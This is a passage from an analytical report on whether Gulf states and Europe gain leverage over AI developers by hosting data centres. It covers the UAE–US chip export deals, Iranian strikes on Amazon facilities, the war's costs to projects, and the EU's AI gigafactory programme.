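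Washington needs Malaysia's help to enforce its export rules. Johari complained that his officials did not know who was importing Nvidia chips and asked the United States for a list of the buyers. American officials can refuse an export licence themselves, but they rely on Malaysian customs officers and regulators to find out whether a chip that arrived in Johor is still there. For now, this cooperation may give Malaysia more bargaining power than the data centres do. That power would shrink if Congress required chips to report their location.

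## What have the Gulf states built, and what did they obtain for it?

The United Arab Emirates has got better terms from Washington than Malaysia has, although it has fewer AI chips it could switch off. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department lifted licence requirements for the main Emirati buyers of AI chips, when nothing was running at the country's largest AI site. Four months later the department tightened the rules for Malaysia, where large sites were running. The UAE's bargaining power must therefore come largely from something other than working data centres.

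### Projects by stage

The six Gulf monarchies had 1,056 megawatts of operating data centre capacity in 2026, 45% of it in the UAE, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026), which summarises an industry report. The total includes data centres that do no AI work, and the best-known AI projects are still mostly plans.

| Project | Operating | Under construction or just built | Announced |
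|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | None in mid-November 2026 | 200 MW | 5,000 MW |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | No separate figure | At most 486 MW, the national total | 1,900 MW by 2030, 6,000 MW by 2034 |
| Qai, Qatar | No separate figure | At most 51 MW, the national total | A $20 billion venture, partly abroad |
| All data centres in the six states | 1,056 MW | 1,189 MW | 8,000 to 10,000 MW for AI in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar |

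The Abu Dhabi campus is the furthest along. The American and Emirati presidents unveiled it in May 2025, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such project outside the United States. The first stage is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site for OpenAI. Builders began clearing land in June 2025. Eighteen months later, G42's subsidiary Khazna had finished two buildings with room for 200 megawatts, according to Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026). Filled with recent chips, the two buildings would have the computing power of about 253,000 H100s.

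Those chips were probably not in regular use by early December. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) reported on 9 December that Khazna had begun commissioning, the stage at which engineers test power and cooling before a customer starts work. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* also describes the buildings as finished but the capacity as still to come. Epoch AI listed the site at zero megawatts on 18 November. The date its timeline gives for the buildings becoming operational, 1 December, is a forecast based on satellite images from November 2025.

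Al Bayan reports a target of adding 250 megawatts per quarter after the first phase, which would bring the site to one gigawatt around the end of 2027. Epoch AI independently expects it to reach one gigawatt in January 2028. At 250 megawatts per quarter, the full 5 gigawatts would take until late 2031. Since the war with Iran, planners have been considering spreading the later stages over several sites.

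Humain, a company that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund set up in 2025, has an even larger final target. Marks's *The Landlord Question* gives its goals as 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034. In November, the data-centre capacity under construction by all companies in Saudi Arabia was about a quarter of Humain's 2030 goal. Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy* describes a partnership with Nvidia for up to 500 megawatts, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips, and another with Nvidia's competitor AMD worth up to $10 billion. A GB300 does about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the first Nvidia order equals about 45,000 H100s, less than a fifth of the first phase in Abu Dhabi.

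Qatar started later. Its sovereign wealth fund backs Qai, a national AI company launched in late 2025, which has a $20 billion joint venture with the investment firm Brookfield, according to Soliman. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the $20 billion would pay for about half a gigawatt, ten times what Qatar has under construction, though some of the money will go to projects in other countries.

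### The terms of the deals

The central agreement dates from May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres for Stargate, the joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. In return, it got access to Nvidia chips and other advanced American technology. Both sides have since added to the exchange.

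| Date | What the UAE or G42 gave | What the UAE or G42 received |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | G42 distanced itself from sensitive Chinese technology | $1.5 billion from Microsoft |
| May 2025 | A promise to cut AI ties with China and to match its own data centres with investment in American ones | A framework for importing chips |
| November 2025 | Security and reporting commitments | A licence for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips |
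| July 2026 | A renewed promise of matching investment | Chips without a licence for the government, G42 and others |

According to Al Majalla, reports in May 2025 put the UAE's planned quota at 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. News agencies reported that 100,000 of these would go to G42 each year and the rest to American companies operating in the country.

The quota was much more than the UAE could use at first. Each chip and its supporting equipment need 1,740 watts, so 500,000 chips a year need 870 megawatts of new IT power annually. Khazna's two newly finished buildings have room for about 115,000 chips. The Commerce Department also released chips slowly. Its November 2025 licence for G42 covered about a third of the company's reported yearly share, and Humain received a licence for the same amount.

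In July 2026 the department replaced this arrangement with a list of approved buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42 receive AI chips in the UAE without a licence. The same applies to Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The list doesn't specify how many chips each buyer can receive. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence or must apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on each application.

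If the November rule on remote access left these approvals in place, the annual quota no longer limits Stargate UAE. The approvals also make it harder for American officials to use individual shipments as leverage. A former Commerce Department official said there would no longer be room for debate within the administration (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Earlier licences for G42 had been contentious, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers.

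It is less clear how much of its AI relationship with China the UAE gave up. Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company, opened a second data centre in Dubai in October 2025 to expand its cloud and AI services, according to Al Bayan. The UAE had agreed to cut AI ties with China five months earlier. Either the promise covers only some companies, such as G42, or the UAE has applied it loosely.

**Investment in the United States.** The UAE also promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) confirms that the UAE renewed this commitment in July. Matching the one-gigawatt Stargate site would cost about $38 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, although the UAE could share that cost with other investors.

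This clause weakens the UAE's leverage as a host. For every megawatt it could one day threaten to switch off in Abu Dhabi, it helps pay for another in the United States, where a developer could move its work. The UAE may earn a return on the American sites and have some say as an investor, but it will have no territorial authority over them.

The matching investment is part of an Emirati plan to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That averages $140 billion a year, or about a quarter of the UAE's economic output in 2025. The total is better read as an ambition than as a payment schedule, though the UAE can also draw on its existing wealth.

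The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, and they must apply again to keep it if they have not become American companies by then. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in July that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. The Commerce Department does not ask Amazon or OpenAI to change nationality to use the same exemption, so it evidently wants more control over G42 than a licence provides.

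Saudi Arabia's arrangement is less generous. Humain has said it will not build on Chinese technology, and it received the November 2025 licence. But it is not on the July list, so its later shipments still need individual approval.

### What produced the concessions

The plan to host the Abu Dhabi site helped the UAE win these terms because it gave the country a reason to need chips. It also gave American companies such as OpenAI and Oracle, which would gain directly from easier shipments, a reason to support the UAE's requests. The UAE cannot have won the terms by threatening to close the site, because builders had not yet cleared the land in May 2025 and the site was still unfinished in July 2026.

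Cheap energy explains little of the outcome. Saudi Arabia charges cloud companies 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with an average of about 9 cents for American industry, according to Marks. Consider a data centre with one gigawatt of IT power whose total use is 30% higher. It consumes about 11.4 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the saving at Saudi prices is:

11.4 billion × $0.042 ≈ $480 million a year

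That is only 1.3% of the $38 billion that the site costs to build and equip. Savings are smaller in the UAE, where data centres pay about 7 cents a kilowatt-hour for electricity in Abu Dhabi and 11 cents in Dubai, which is more than the American average. Marks also cites a Saudi energy research centre's estimate that low prices cut the lifetime cost of a data centre by 30%, but cheaper electricity alone could not save nearly that much at a site full of expensive AI chips.

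The Gulf's energy may also become more expensive as demand grows. The full campus in Abu Dhabi could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current power demand (Zanon 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). In a high-growth scenario that Marks cites, AI data centres use up to 11.6% of Saudi electricity by 2030. The Saudi government pays much of the cost of keeping prices low, and at that scale it might have to charge data centres more or pass the cost on to households and other industries.

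Money had a clearer role. The Commerce Department made matching investment part of the 2025 framework and mentioned it again when announcing the July rule. It also cited existing Emirati investment in the United States, which it valued at more than $1 trillion. American AI companies need a great deal of capital, and few other governments can offer as much as the UAE's.

The UAE seems to have obtained the July 2026 upgrade mainly through military cooperation. The first reason the Commerce Department gave was the country's status as a "Major Defense Partner" and its support in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli campaign against Iran that began in February. The rule also eased exports of military equipment, satellites and spacecraft, which have little to do with data centres. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access to AI* also presents chip access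 as a reward for military help.

A comparison with Saudi Arabia supports this explanation. Saudi Arabia has cheap energy and a large sovereign wealth fund, and in November it had slightly more data centre capacity under construction than the UAE. But Freifeld notes that Saudi Arabia is not in the favoured group of countries, mostly NATO members and other American allies, that the UAE joined in July. The UAE is the only member of the group that does not belong to the international export control regimes. The two countries also differ in other ways, including G42's earlier break with Chinese suppliers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the war.

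Critics suspect that business ties also influenced the decision. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected that "the UAE royal behind G42 and MGX" had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to President Trump's family. MGX is an Abu Dhabi investment company that G42 and the state investor Mubadala founded in 2024. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) adds that MGX used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Under the July rule, officials will "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX. These facts do not show that the business ties influenced the decision, but other host countries could hardly rely on such ties as a model.

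Investment probably did the most to secure the May 2025 framework, and military cooperation the most to secure the upgrade a year later. Hosting gave the two governments something to negotiate over. A country that offers only land and power is unlikely to get the same terms.

### Investment in American developers

Gulf funds also own shares in American AI companies, which gives them a route to influence that doesn't depend on hosting. MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority both invested in xAI, according to Soliman. They were among the investors in a funding round that raised $20 billion in January 2026. In July, Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund* reported that MGX had raised $49 billion for AI and was aiming for more than $100 billion in assets. Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund has joined MGX, Microsoft and the American investment firm BlackRock in a partnership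 that aims to raise $30 billion for AI infrastructure, or up to $100 billion with debt.

These are large sums even for AI companies. MGX's $49 billion would cover about five quarters of Anthropic's spending on compute at its third-quarter 2026 rate. But the industry is on course to spend nearly $1 trillion on chips and data centres in 2026, so a developer that falls out with one Gulf fund can look for money elsewhere.

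An investor has the most influence when a company needs its next round of funding. After that, influence depends on the votes, board seats or vetoes that come with the shares, and a small shareholder may have none of these. But investing has some advantages over hosting data centres. A Gulf fund keeps its shares in a developer even if the developer moves all its chips out of the region. It can also offer money without an American licence for Nvidia chips, although the US government can review foreign investments in sensitive companies.

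A government can also use investment to attract tenants. In November 2025, Humain led a $900 million funding round for Luma AI, an American company that makes video models, and the two announced plans for a 2-gigawatt AI site in Saudi Arabia. The planned capacity exceeds Humain's 2030 target for all its sites combined, so Luma is unlikely to use close to the full amount soon. The deal may show that Humain can attract a customer by funding it, but it is weaker evidence that a developer would choose Saudi Arabia without the money.

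### Influence over frontier models

None of the reported terms gives a Gulf government a say in how a developer trains, tests or releases a frontier model. They concern chips, investment, security and China. OpenAI's promise to make ChatGPT available throughout the UAE affects who can use its models, but doesn't require OpenAI to build them differently. Confidential terms could grant such a say, though a government that had won one would have good reason to announce it.

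The intended use of Stargate UAE may also limit this kind of influence. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished site could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. That work would be inference, much of it for local users, so if the UAE shut down the site, it would disrupt its own public services and businesses as well as OpenAI's business.

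A Gulf state would have a better chance of influencing training if developers trained their main models there. Marks notes that American developers have committed most of their training compute through 2027 to long-term agreements with companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which leaves only marginal training runs for other locations. The Abu Dhabi site should reach one gigawatt as those commitments begin to expire, so it could compete for larger runs from 2028.

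Developers would also want to know which country's law governs the weights of a model that an American company trains in Saudi Arabia, and whether the Saudi government could refuse a US government demand for information about the model. Marks raises both questions, and neither is settled. Marks thinks this uncertainty partly explains why Gulf data centre operators have announced few training partnerships and many more inference contracts.

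### Partner or customer?

Soliman sees the Gulf as a partner the United States needs, an "external accelerator" for American AI. American companies want to add compute faster than the US electricity grid allows, and Gulf governments can supply power, land and money quickly. In this view the United States also gains politically, because data centres full of American chips leave less room for Chinese technology in the Middle East, South Asia and parts of Africa.

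The Gulf looks fast compared with Europe, where Al Majalla reports waits of two to ten years for a grid connection, but less so compared with the United States. The first two buildings in Abu Dhabi took 18 months from land clearing to completion and still need commissioning, while OpenAI's first phase in Abilene took 13 months. The war may have slowed work in Abu Dhabi, but the UAE has not yet shown that it can build faster than the best American sites, so its money may be more useful to American developers than its speed.

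Marks, more sceptically, describes Saudi Arabia as a would-be landlord that would own the buildings and supply the power, while tenants brought the chips, models and customers. Marks still thinks a compute landlord has a stronger position than an oil exporter, because a tenant's data, model weights and customer relationships are on the landlord's property and are costly to move. This seems overstated for frontier developers, who can keep copies of their models elsewhere. Marks also describes inference as "migratory", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that moving is costly for tenants.

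A host also needs customers for its compute. Marks doubts that Western companies will want enough compute in the Gulf to fill Humain's planned sites. Chinese developers would be natural customers because they are short of chips, but Washington could make further chip shipments conditional on Humain dropping them.

Marks contrasts two ways a host country can develop. Singapore spent more than 30 years building up its semiconductor industry through universities, skilled workers and local design companies. Ireland has hosted hyperscalers for decades but, in Marks's view, remains a landlord with little technological capability of its own. Saudi Arabia has the money to follow Singapore's example, but it still spends far more on infrastructure than on research.

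For now, the Gulf states are more like customers than partners in frontier development, although the UAE is an unusually favoured one. It has obtained more chips and fewer restrictions, while the United States has obtained investment on its own soil and commitments about China. If G42 becomes an American company, the US government will gain authority over the firm that owns the buildings in Abu Dhabi and probably owns the chips. The Emirati government would still control the land, permits and electricity, but the site's owner, operators, developer and chip supplier would all be American.

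## How has the Iran war changed the Gulf's value as a host?

Gulf states have long marketed themselves as safe havens for foreign business. The war that began on 28 February 2026, with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, has badly damaged that reputation. Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official, called the war an "economic earthquake" for the Gulf states. Iran fired missiles and drones at neighbours that host American forces, and hit several data centres within days.

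### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides each of its cloud regions into "availability zones", separate sites meant to keep a service running when one fails. In early March, drones "directly struck" two AWS facilities in the UAE, and a strike near a third facility, in Bahrain, damaged infrastructure there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

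The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at the same time, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, so customers who had followed standard advice and spread their work across zones could still lose service. Using several zones protects well against a fire or power cut at one site, but an attacker can hit more than one.

According to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026), Amazon expected at the end of April that repairs in the UAE would take several more months, and its status page listed 37 services there as disrupted. On 15 September the company announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of the three UAE zones or only in Bahrain, where the damage covered several zones, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East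 Availability Zones* (2026). Amazon is replacing the equipment and promised an update "in the coming months". StatusGator, which tracks outages, lists the UAE disruption as ongoing and the September notice as the latest update.

Most customers had restarted in other regions by then, using backups or data they could still reach. A developer would do much the same if a host government closed a site, so the restarts are some evidence that cloud work can leave a country quickly. They are weaker evidence about frontier AI, because the damaged sites were not AI data centres and their customers could spread across Amazon's other regions. OpenAI would find it harder to replace 250,000 H100-equivalents in one place.

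### The threat to the Abu Dhabi campus

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. The video showed a map of the supposed location, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack during the war.

Reuters reported in September (via The Straits Times) that the UAE was quietly revising its plans for the full 5-gigawatt campus. Four of its six sources said the single 26-square-kilometre site would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering putting some underground and the most sensitive, such as those with military data, inside mountains. The new design also includes interceptors for drones and missiles and equipment to jam their signals.

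G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the project's specifics were under continuous review for security and resilience. This is compatible with the Reuters account, because the first phase is going ahead with only some changes to protect it from air attack. Plans for the rest of the campus are likely to change. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a decision, or how the changes would affect cost and schedule.

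The threat of attack remains. The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum of understanding in June, but President Trump declared the ceasefire over in July (Abraham, *Ceasefire over, talks on*). They have continued to exchange strikes, though less intensely than at the start, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). On 4 December Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz non-negotiable. CBS News' *Live Updates* also reports that Trump thought it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes. Companies now have to allow for another round of attacks during the working life of any Gulf site they commit to.

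### Why a vulnerable site gives its host less leverage

A host's best offer to a developer is years of uninterrupted computing. The UAE can promise permits and electricity, but it cannot rule out an Iranian attack on the site. A developer will therefore pay less for the same capacity or ask the host to pay to protect it.

The war also weakens the host's threats, because the precautions a sensible developer takes against missile strikes also protect it if the host government orders a shutdown. The developer keeps copies of its models in other countries, arranges spare capacity there and puts only work it could do without in the vulnerable site. If OpenAI has planned for losing its Abu Dhabi site to an Iranian attack, it will have less to fear from an Emirati shutdown order.

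Iran also gains some influence over the site without hosting anything. It can threaten to destroy the machines and would lose little by doing so, whereas the UAE would lose its own investment by switching them off. Iran has nothing comparable to offer a developer except an end to its attacks, and its demands concern the war and the strait rather than AI. But its threat is more believable than one from the UAE, because it has already hit data centres.

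### The cost to a project

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how the war might change the value of their model 100-megawatt data centre. The last row of the table converts their percentages to dollars, using the American site's lifetime value of about $10 billion.

| | Before the war | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added delay | None | 6 months | 12 months |
| Added cost of construction and other non-computing items | None | 10% | 20% |
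| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital spending | None | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value in the UAE compared with the US | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |
| Difference in money | +$350 million | −$170 million | −$780 million |

In both war scenarios, the UAE loses the room it had to make demands. It would have to offer a company $170 million after a short war, or $780 million after a prolonged one, just to match an American site. The UAE can afford either sum, but a host that has to pay companies to come is in a poor position to set conditions on how they develop AI.

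In the first scenario, the six-month delay costs the American version of the site $353 million, about two-thirds of the $520 million fall in the UAE's relative position. The war could cause such delays. It has disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which bring in construction materials, and the engineers and managers that large projects need may be reluctant to work in the UAE without extra pay.

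It is unclear which scenario is closer to what happened. The war has lasted more than nine months, but the fighting has eased since the early stages, and builders still finished the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi in 2026. The first phase of construction therefore looks closer to the short-war scenario. The later phases could easily be delayed by a year if officials redesign them around several protected sites.

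Insurance may cost more than either scenario assumes. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover, while insurers reduced the amounts they would cover. Many ordinary commercial policies exclude damage from armed conflict altogether. By Epoch AI's estimate of building costs, a data centre with 100 megawatts of IT power costs about $3.8 billion. If the reported price buys a year's cover for the whole site, the yearly premium is:

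$3.8 billion × 0.05 = $190 million

That is nearly a month's revenue for such a site, and five times the allowance in the prolonged-war scenario. But the quoted price dates from early in the war, and some measures of financial risk in the Gulf have since stabilised. A state-backed owner such as G42 could also go without insurance, in which case the Emirati state would bear the loss if Iran hit the site.

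### Hardening and American protection

A data centre built to survive an attack may eventually be more dependable than an ordinary one. Blast-resistant walls and air defences would reduce the damage from drones, and the backup power and cooling in the reported redesign would also help during normal breakdowns. If the UAE pays for these protections and the sites keep running through another round of fighting, it will have a better claim to reliability than before the war.

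The campus could still be useful for training if it were spread over several sites. If officials divided the remaining 4 gigawatts among eight sites, each would have 500 megawatts, and 200 megawatts is enough to train nearly any model released so far.

But dispersal offers limited protection. Amazon's zones were also separate sites, and Iran disabled enough of them at once that the backup arrangements failed. All of the UAE is within range of Iranian drones, so spreading data centres around the country offers less protection than having copies in Europe or the United States. Underground sites would withstand attacks better but take longer to build, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that speed was the UAE's main advantage.

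Fortifying a data centre would give the host more leverage over a foreign company if that company paid for the work. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 pays for the buildings, so spending more to fortify them would mostly give the Emirati side more to lose from a shutdown.

The war may have tied the UAE and the United States closer together. Shortly before it began, Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin argued in CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* that data centres would draw Washington into the Gulf as oil had, because the United States would rely on the region to expand AI quickly while Gulf governments relied on American technology. They also warned that data centres would be vulnerable to attack, as oil facilities were. In 2019, drone strikes on two Saudi oil plants disrupted nearly half of the country's oil production.

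The United States eased chip exports to the UAE in July, citing its help in the war, and the presence of American companies at data centres there gives Washington another reason to defend the country. Both make the UAE more attractive to developers. They add much less to its ability to threaten those developers, because a government that needs American help against Iranian missiles would take a great risk by switching off an American company's machines.

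American involvement also attracts attacks. Iran fired on countries because they hosted American forces, and it singled out Amazon for supporting those forces. A data centre full of American chips next to an American base may be easier to defend than most, but Iran has more reason to hit it.

Investment has continued despite this. Amazon says it remains committed to customers in both countries, and OpenAI told Reuters it was making "good progress" in the UAE. This suggests companies have not given up on the Gulf, but they decided on much of the spending before the war. New long-term contracts for the later phases in Abu Dhabi would be better evidence that developers still want to depend on the region.

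### The global build-out

The war has had little visible effect on the growth of compute worldwide. In April, Josh You argued in Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) that the war probably would not seriously disrupt the build-out even if the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed for many more months. The closure had disrupted a fifth of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, gets 30 to 40% of its electricity from gas.

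Chipmakers can pay much more for power than they do now. TSMC's electricity cost about $3 billion in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue, so by You's estimate, prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten production. The Gulf also supplied about a third of the world's helium, which factories use to cool silicon wafers, but chipmakers can probably outbid other buyers.

Most AI data centres are in the United States, where gas prices stayed stable. The country produces more gas than it uses, and its export terminals were already running at capacity, so foreign buyers could not bid up the American price. You was more concerned about planned data centres in Europe and Asia. A 10 to 20% increase in total costs could end some of those projects, although the United States might eventually build the capacity instead.

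Two weeks later, Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026) was more pessimistic, reporting that the war threatened supplies of the industrial materials chipmakers need. Later evidence favours You's account, as TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were still running at full capacity in May.

If the AI build-out could continue through months of war in the Gulf, it did not depend much on Gulf data centres, and a Gulf government would hardly have stopped it by shutting them down. But this conclusion applies only to early 2026, when the Gulf had few AI chips running. The region would matter more if it had several gigawatts of AI capacity.

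You doubts that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres, because its economies, electricity supply and workforce are small compared with those of the United States, Europe or the rest of Asia. Even if it reached 10% of world compute and then lost all of it, the world would recover its previous total in about six weeks if compute kept doubling every nine months. The companies using those sites could suffer for longer.

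The Gulf's money may matter more than its role as a host. You rates the risk that a long war disrupts Gulf investment in AI as high, because oil and gas profits supply the investment funds. Developers have made some effort to get this money. In a leaked memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest and explained why he would seek it despite moral reservations. Still, You estimates Gulf investment in AI at tens of billions of dollars a year, a small part of the industry's total spending.

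The war has made this source of influence more dependent on Washington as well, because Gulf governments now rely on American escorts for part of the income they invest in American AI companies. About 20 million barrels of oil a day used to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, but in April Saudi Arabia and the UAE could send only a little over 5 million a day around it by pipeline. CBS News reported that by December the US military had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships and 2 billion barrels of crude oil out of the Gulf.

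## Does Europe have leverage as a host?

European governments can offer developers more safety from missiles than Gulf states can, but they host very little frontier compute. In June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all of Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. They put the EU's share of the world's high-performance AI compute at less than 5%.

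Much of that share is probably in small or unreported data centres. Five per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be one million, about twice what New Carlisle had at the time. Small sites can serve European users well, but a government that closed one would barely affect a developer.

### Projects and their users

Most of Europe's largest sites and plans involve foreign owners, foreign users or both.

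| Project | Stage | Owners or builders | Main user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sines, Portugal | Operating | Start Campus (site), Nscale (chips) | Microsoft |
| Mistral's campus near Paris | Operating | Mistral | Mistral |
| Narvik, Norway | Under construction in 2026 | Nscale, backed by Aker | Microsoft |
| Loughton, near London | Planned for 2027 | Nscale | Microsoft |
| Fouju, near Paris | 1,400 MW announced, first phase due in 2028 | MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral, Nvidia | Not settled |
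| EU gigafactories | Bidding | Consortia not yet chosen | European public bodies and companies, possibly hyperscalers |

The Abu Dhabi investor MGX would own part of a data centre at Fouju, in France. The UAE would then have some influence there as an owner, while France would have authority over the territory.

Microsoft probably uses its European sites mainly for inference, since it sells cloud services to customers across the continent. Mistral, a French developer, trains and runs its own models. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, describes Mistral's Paris campus as one of the EU's largest AI data centres, but adds that the company has not kept pace with OpenAI or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

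A shortage of chips is only part of the reason. In March 2026 Mistral announced financing for 13,800 GB300 chips at the campus, with about the computing power of 35,000 H100s. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 weeks. France would also have authority over Mistral without the data centre, because the company has its headquarters in Paris.

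OpenAI announced two European sites in 2025, Stargate Norway and Stargate UK, both with Nscale. In April 2026 it paused the British project, citing energy costs and regulation, and Microsoft reportedly took Norwegian capacity that Nscale had intended for OpenAI. The Norwegian site kept its value because another customer wanted it, but neither government had leverage over OpenAI, which could leave before it depended on either site. OpenAI instead put pressure on Britain by making its return conditional on better terms.

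### The gigafactory programme

The EU's main attempt to change this, its programme for AI gigafactories, has moved slowly. Gigafactories are large data centres that private consortia will build with public support.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The Commission announces the programme |
| June 2025 | 76 groups send non-binding expressions of interest |
| Early 2026 | A new regulation provides the legal basis |
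| 30 July 2026 | The call for bids opens, with a deadline of 12 November |
| October 2026 | The deadline moves to 3 December |
| 5 November 2026 | The deadline for one of two groups of sites moves again, to 4 February 2027 |
| Early 2027 | Planned selection of winners |
| Second half of 2028 | First sites due to open, if they keep to the planned 18 months |

Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) linked the October extension to a lack of bids. That is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and companies often bid at the last moment. Public money was a clearer problem. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that the November extension gave member states time to complete their budget procedures and commit funds. (EuroHPC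 JU is the joint European body that runs the programme and the EU's shared supercomputers.)

Construction under the programme had not begun by early December 2026, because EuroHPC JU had not chosen any winners. Some bidders were still arranging land. Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d'IA* (2026) reported on 18 November that the Catalan government had approved the sale of a site at Móra la Nova for a bid due two weeks later. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) described a group that includes Nokia, Nscale and the telecoms company Telia. The group planned to link sites in Finland, Estonia and Latvia with one in Sweden, but had not picked the Swedish location.

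The name suggests larger sites than the EU is asking for. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), four sites must have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three must have at least 100,000. At 1,740 watts per chip, the minimum for the whole programme is:

(4 × 75,000 + 3 × 100,000) × 1,740 watts ≈ 1,040 megawatts

The seven gigafactories together need about one gigawatt, the planned size of Stargate UAE. Depending on the chips, that is enough to run between 1.3 and 2 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 in Tennessee already has nearly 1.5 million. If world compute grows between 2.5 and 3.3 times a year until mid-2028, even two million will be 0.5 to 1% of the total. Leicht guessed in 2025 that the gigafactories and France's own projects would reach perhaps 2%, but expected them to open in early 2027. If a host closed sites with 1%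 of world compute, growth at these rates would replace the loss in three or four days.

At a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen spoke of seven AI gigafactories and about €30 billion in funding, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The plan is for €10 billion of public money to attract €20 billion from companies. But only about €1 billion of EU money is firm, and member states are expected to at least match it. Another €4 billion depends on the EU budget that begins in 2028, which governments have not yet agreed.

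Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU and its member states will promise to buy computing time once the gigafactories are running, but will not own them. At each site, the EU can spend at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must spend at least as much as the EU does. The consortium building the site pays for construction and has to find other customers for the remaining capacity.

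Those customers may be American hyperscalers. The tender lets them be anchor customers and keep control of the services they provide, without having to meet some of the conditions meant to protect European sovereignty. Open Future sees a tension, because the companies most able to fill the sites are the ones whose dominance the programme is supposed to reduce. A public buyer with a third of the capacity could bargain with the operator but might have no say over what a hyperscaler runs in its own part of the building.

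The hardware will also be mostly American. *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity* describes letters of intent that the Commission signed with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm as a follow-up to the EU's trade deal with the United States. The letters are meant to secure chips for the winning consortia, so the programme depends on American goodwill from the start.

### Grid queues

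A company that wants a large grid connection applies to the network operator, which checks whether the existing lines and substations can carry the load. If they cannot, the company waits while the operator reinforces them, which requires permits, land and transformers. Many operators have handled applications in the order they arrived, so a speculative project can hold a place ahead of one that is ready to build.

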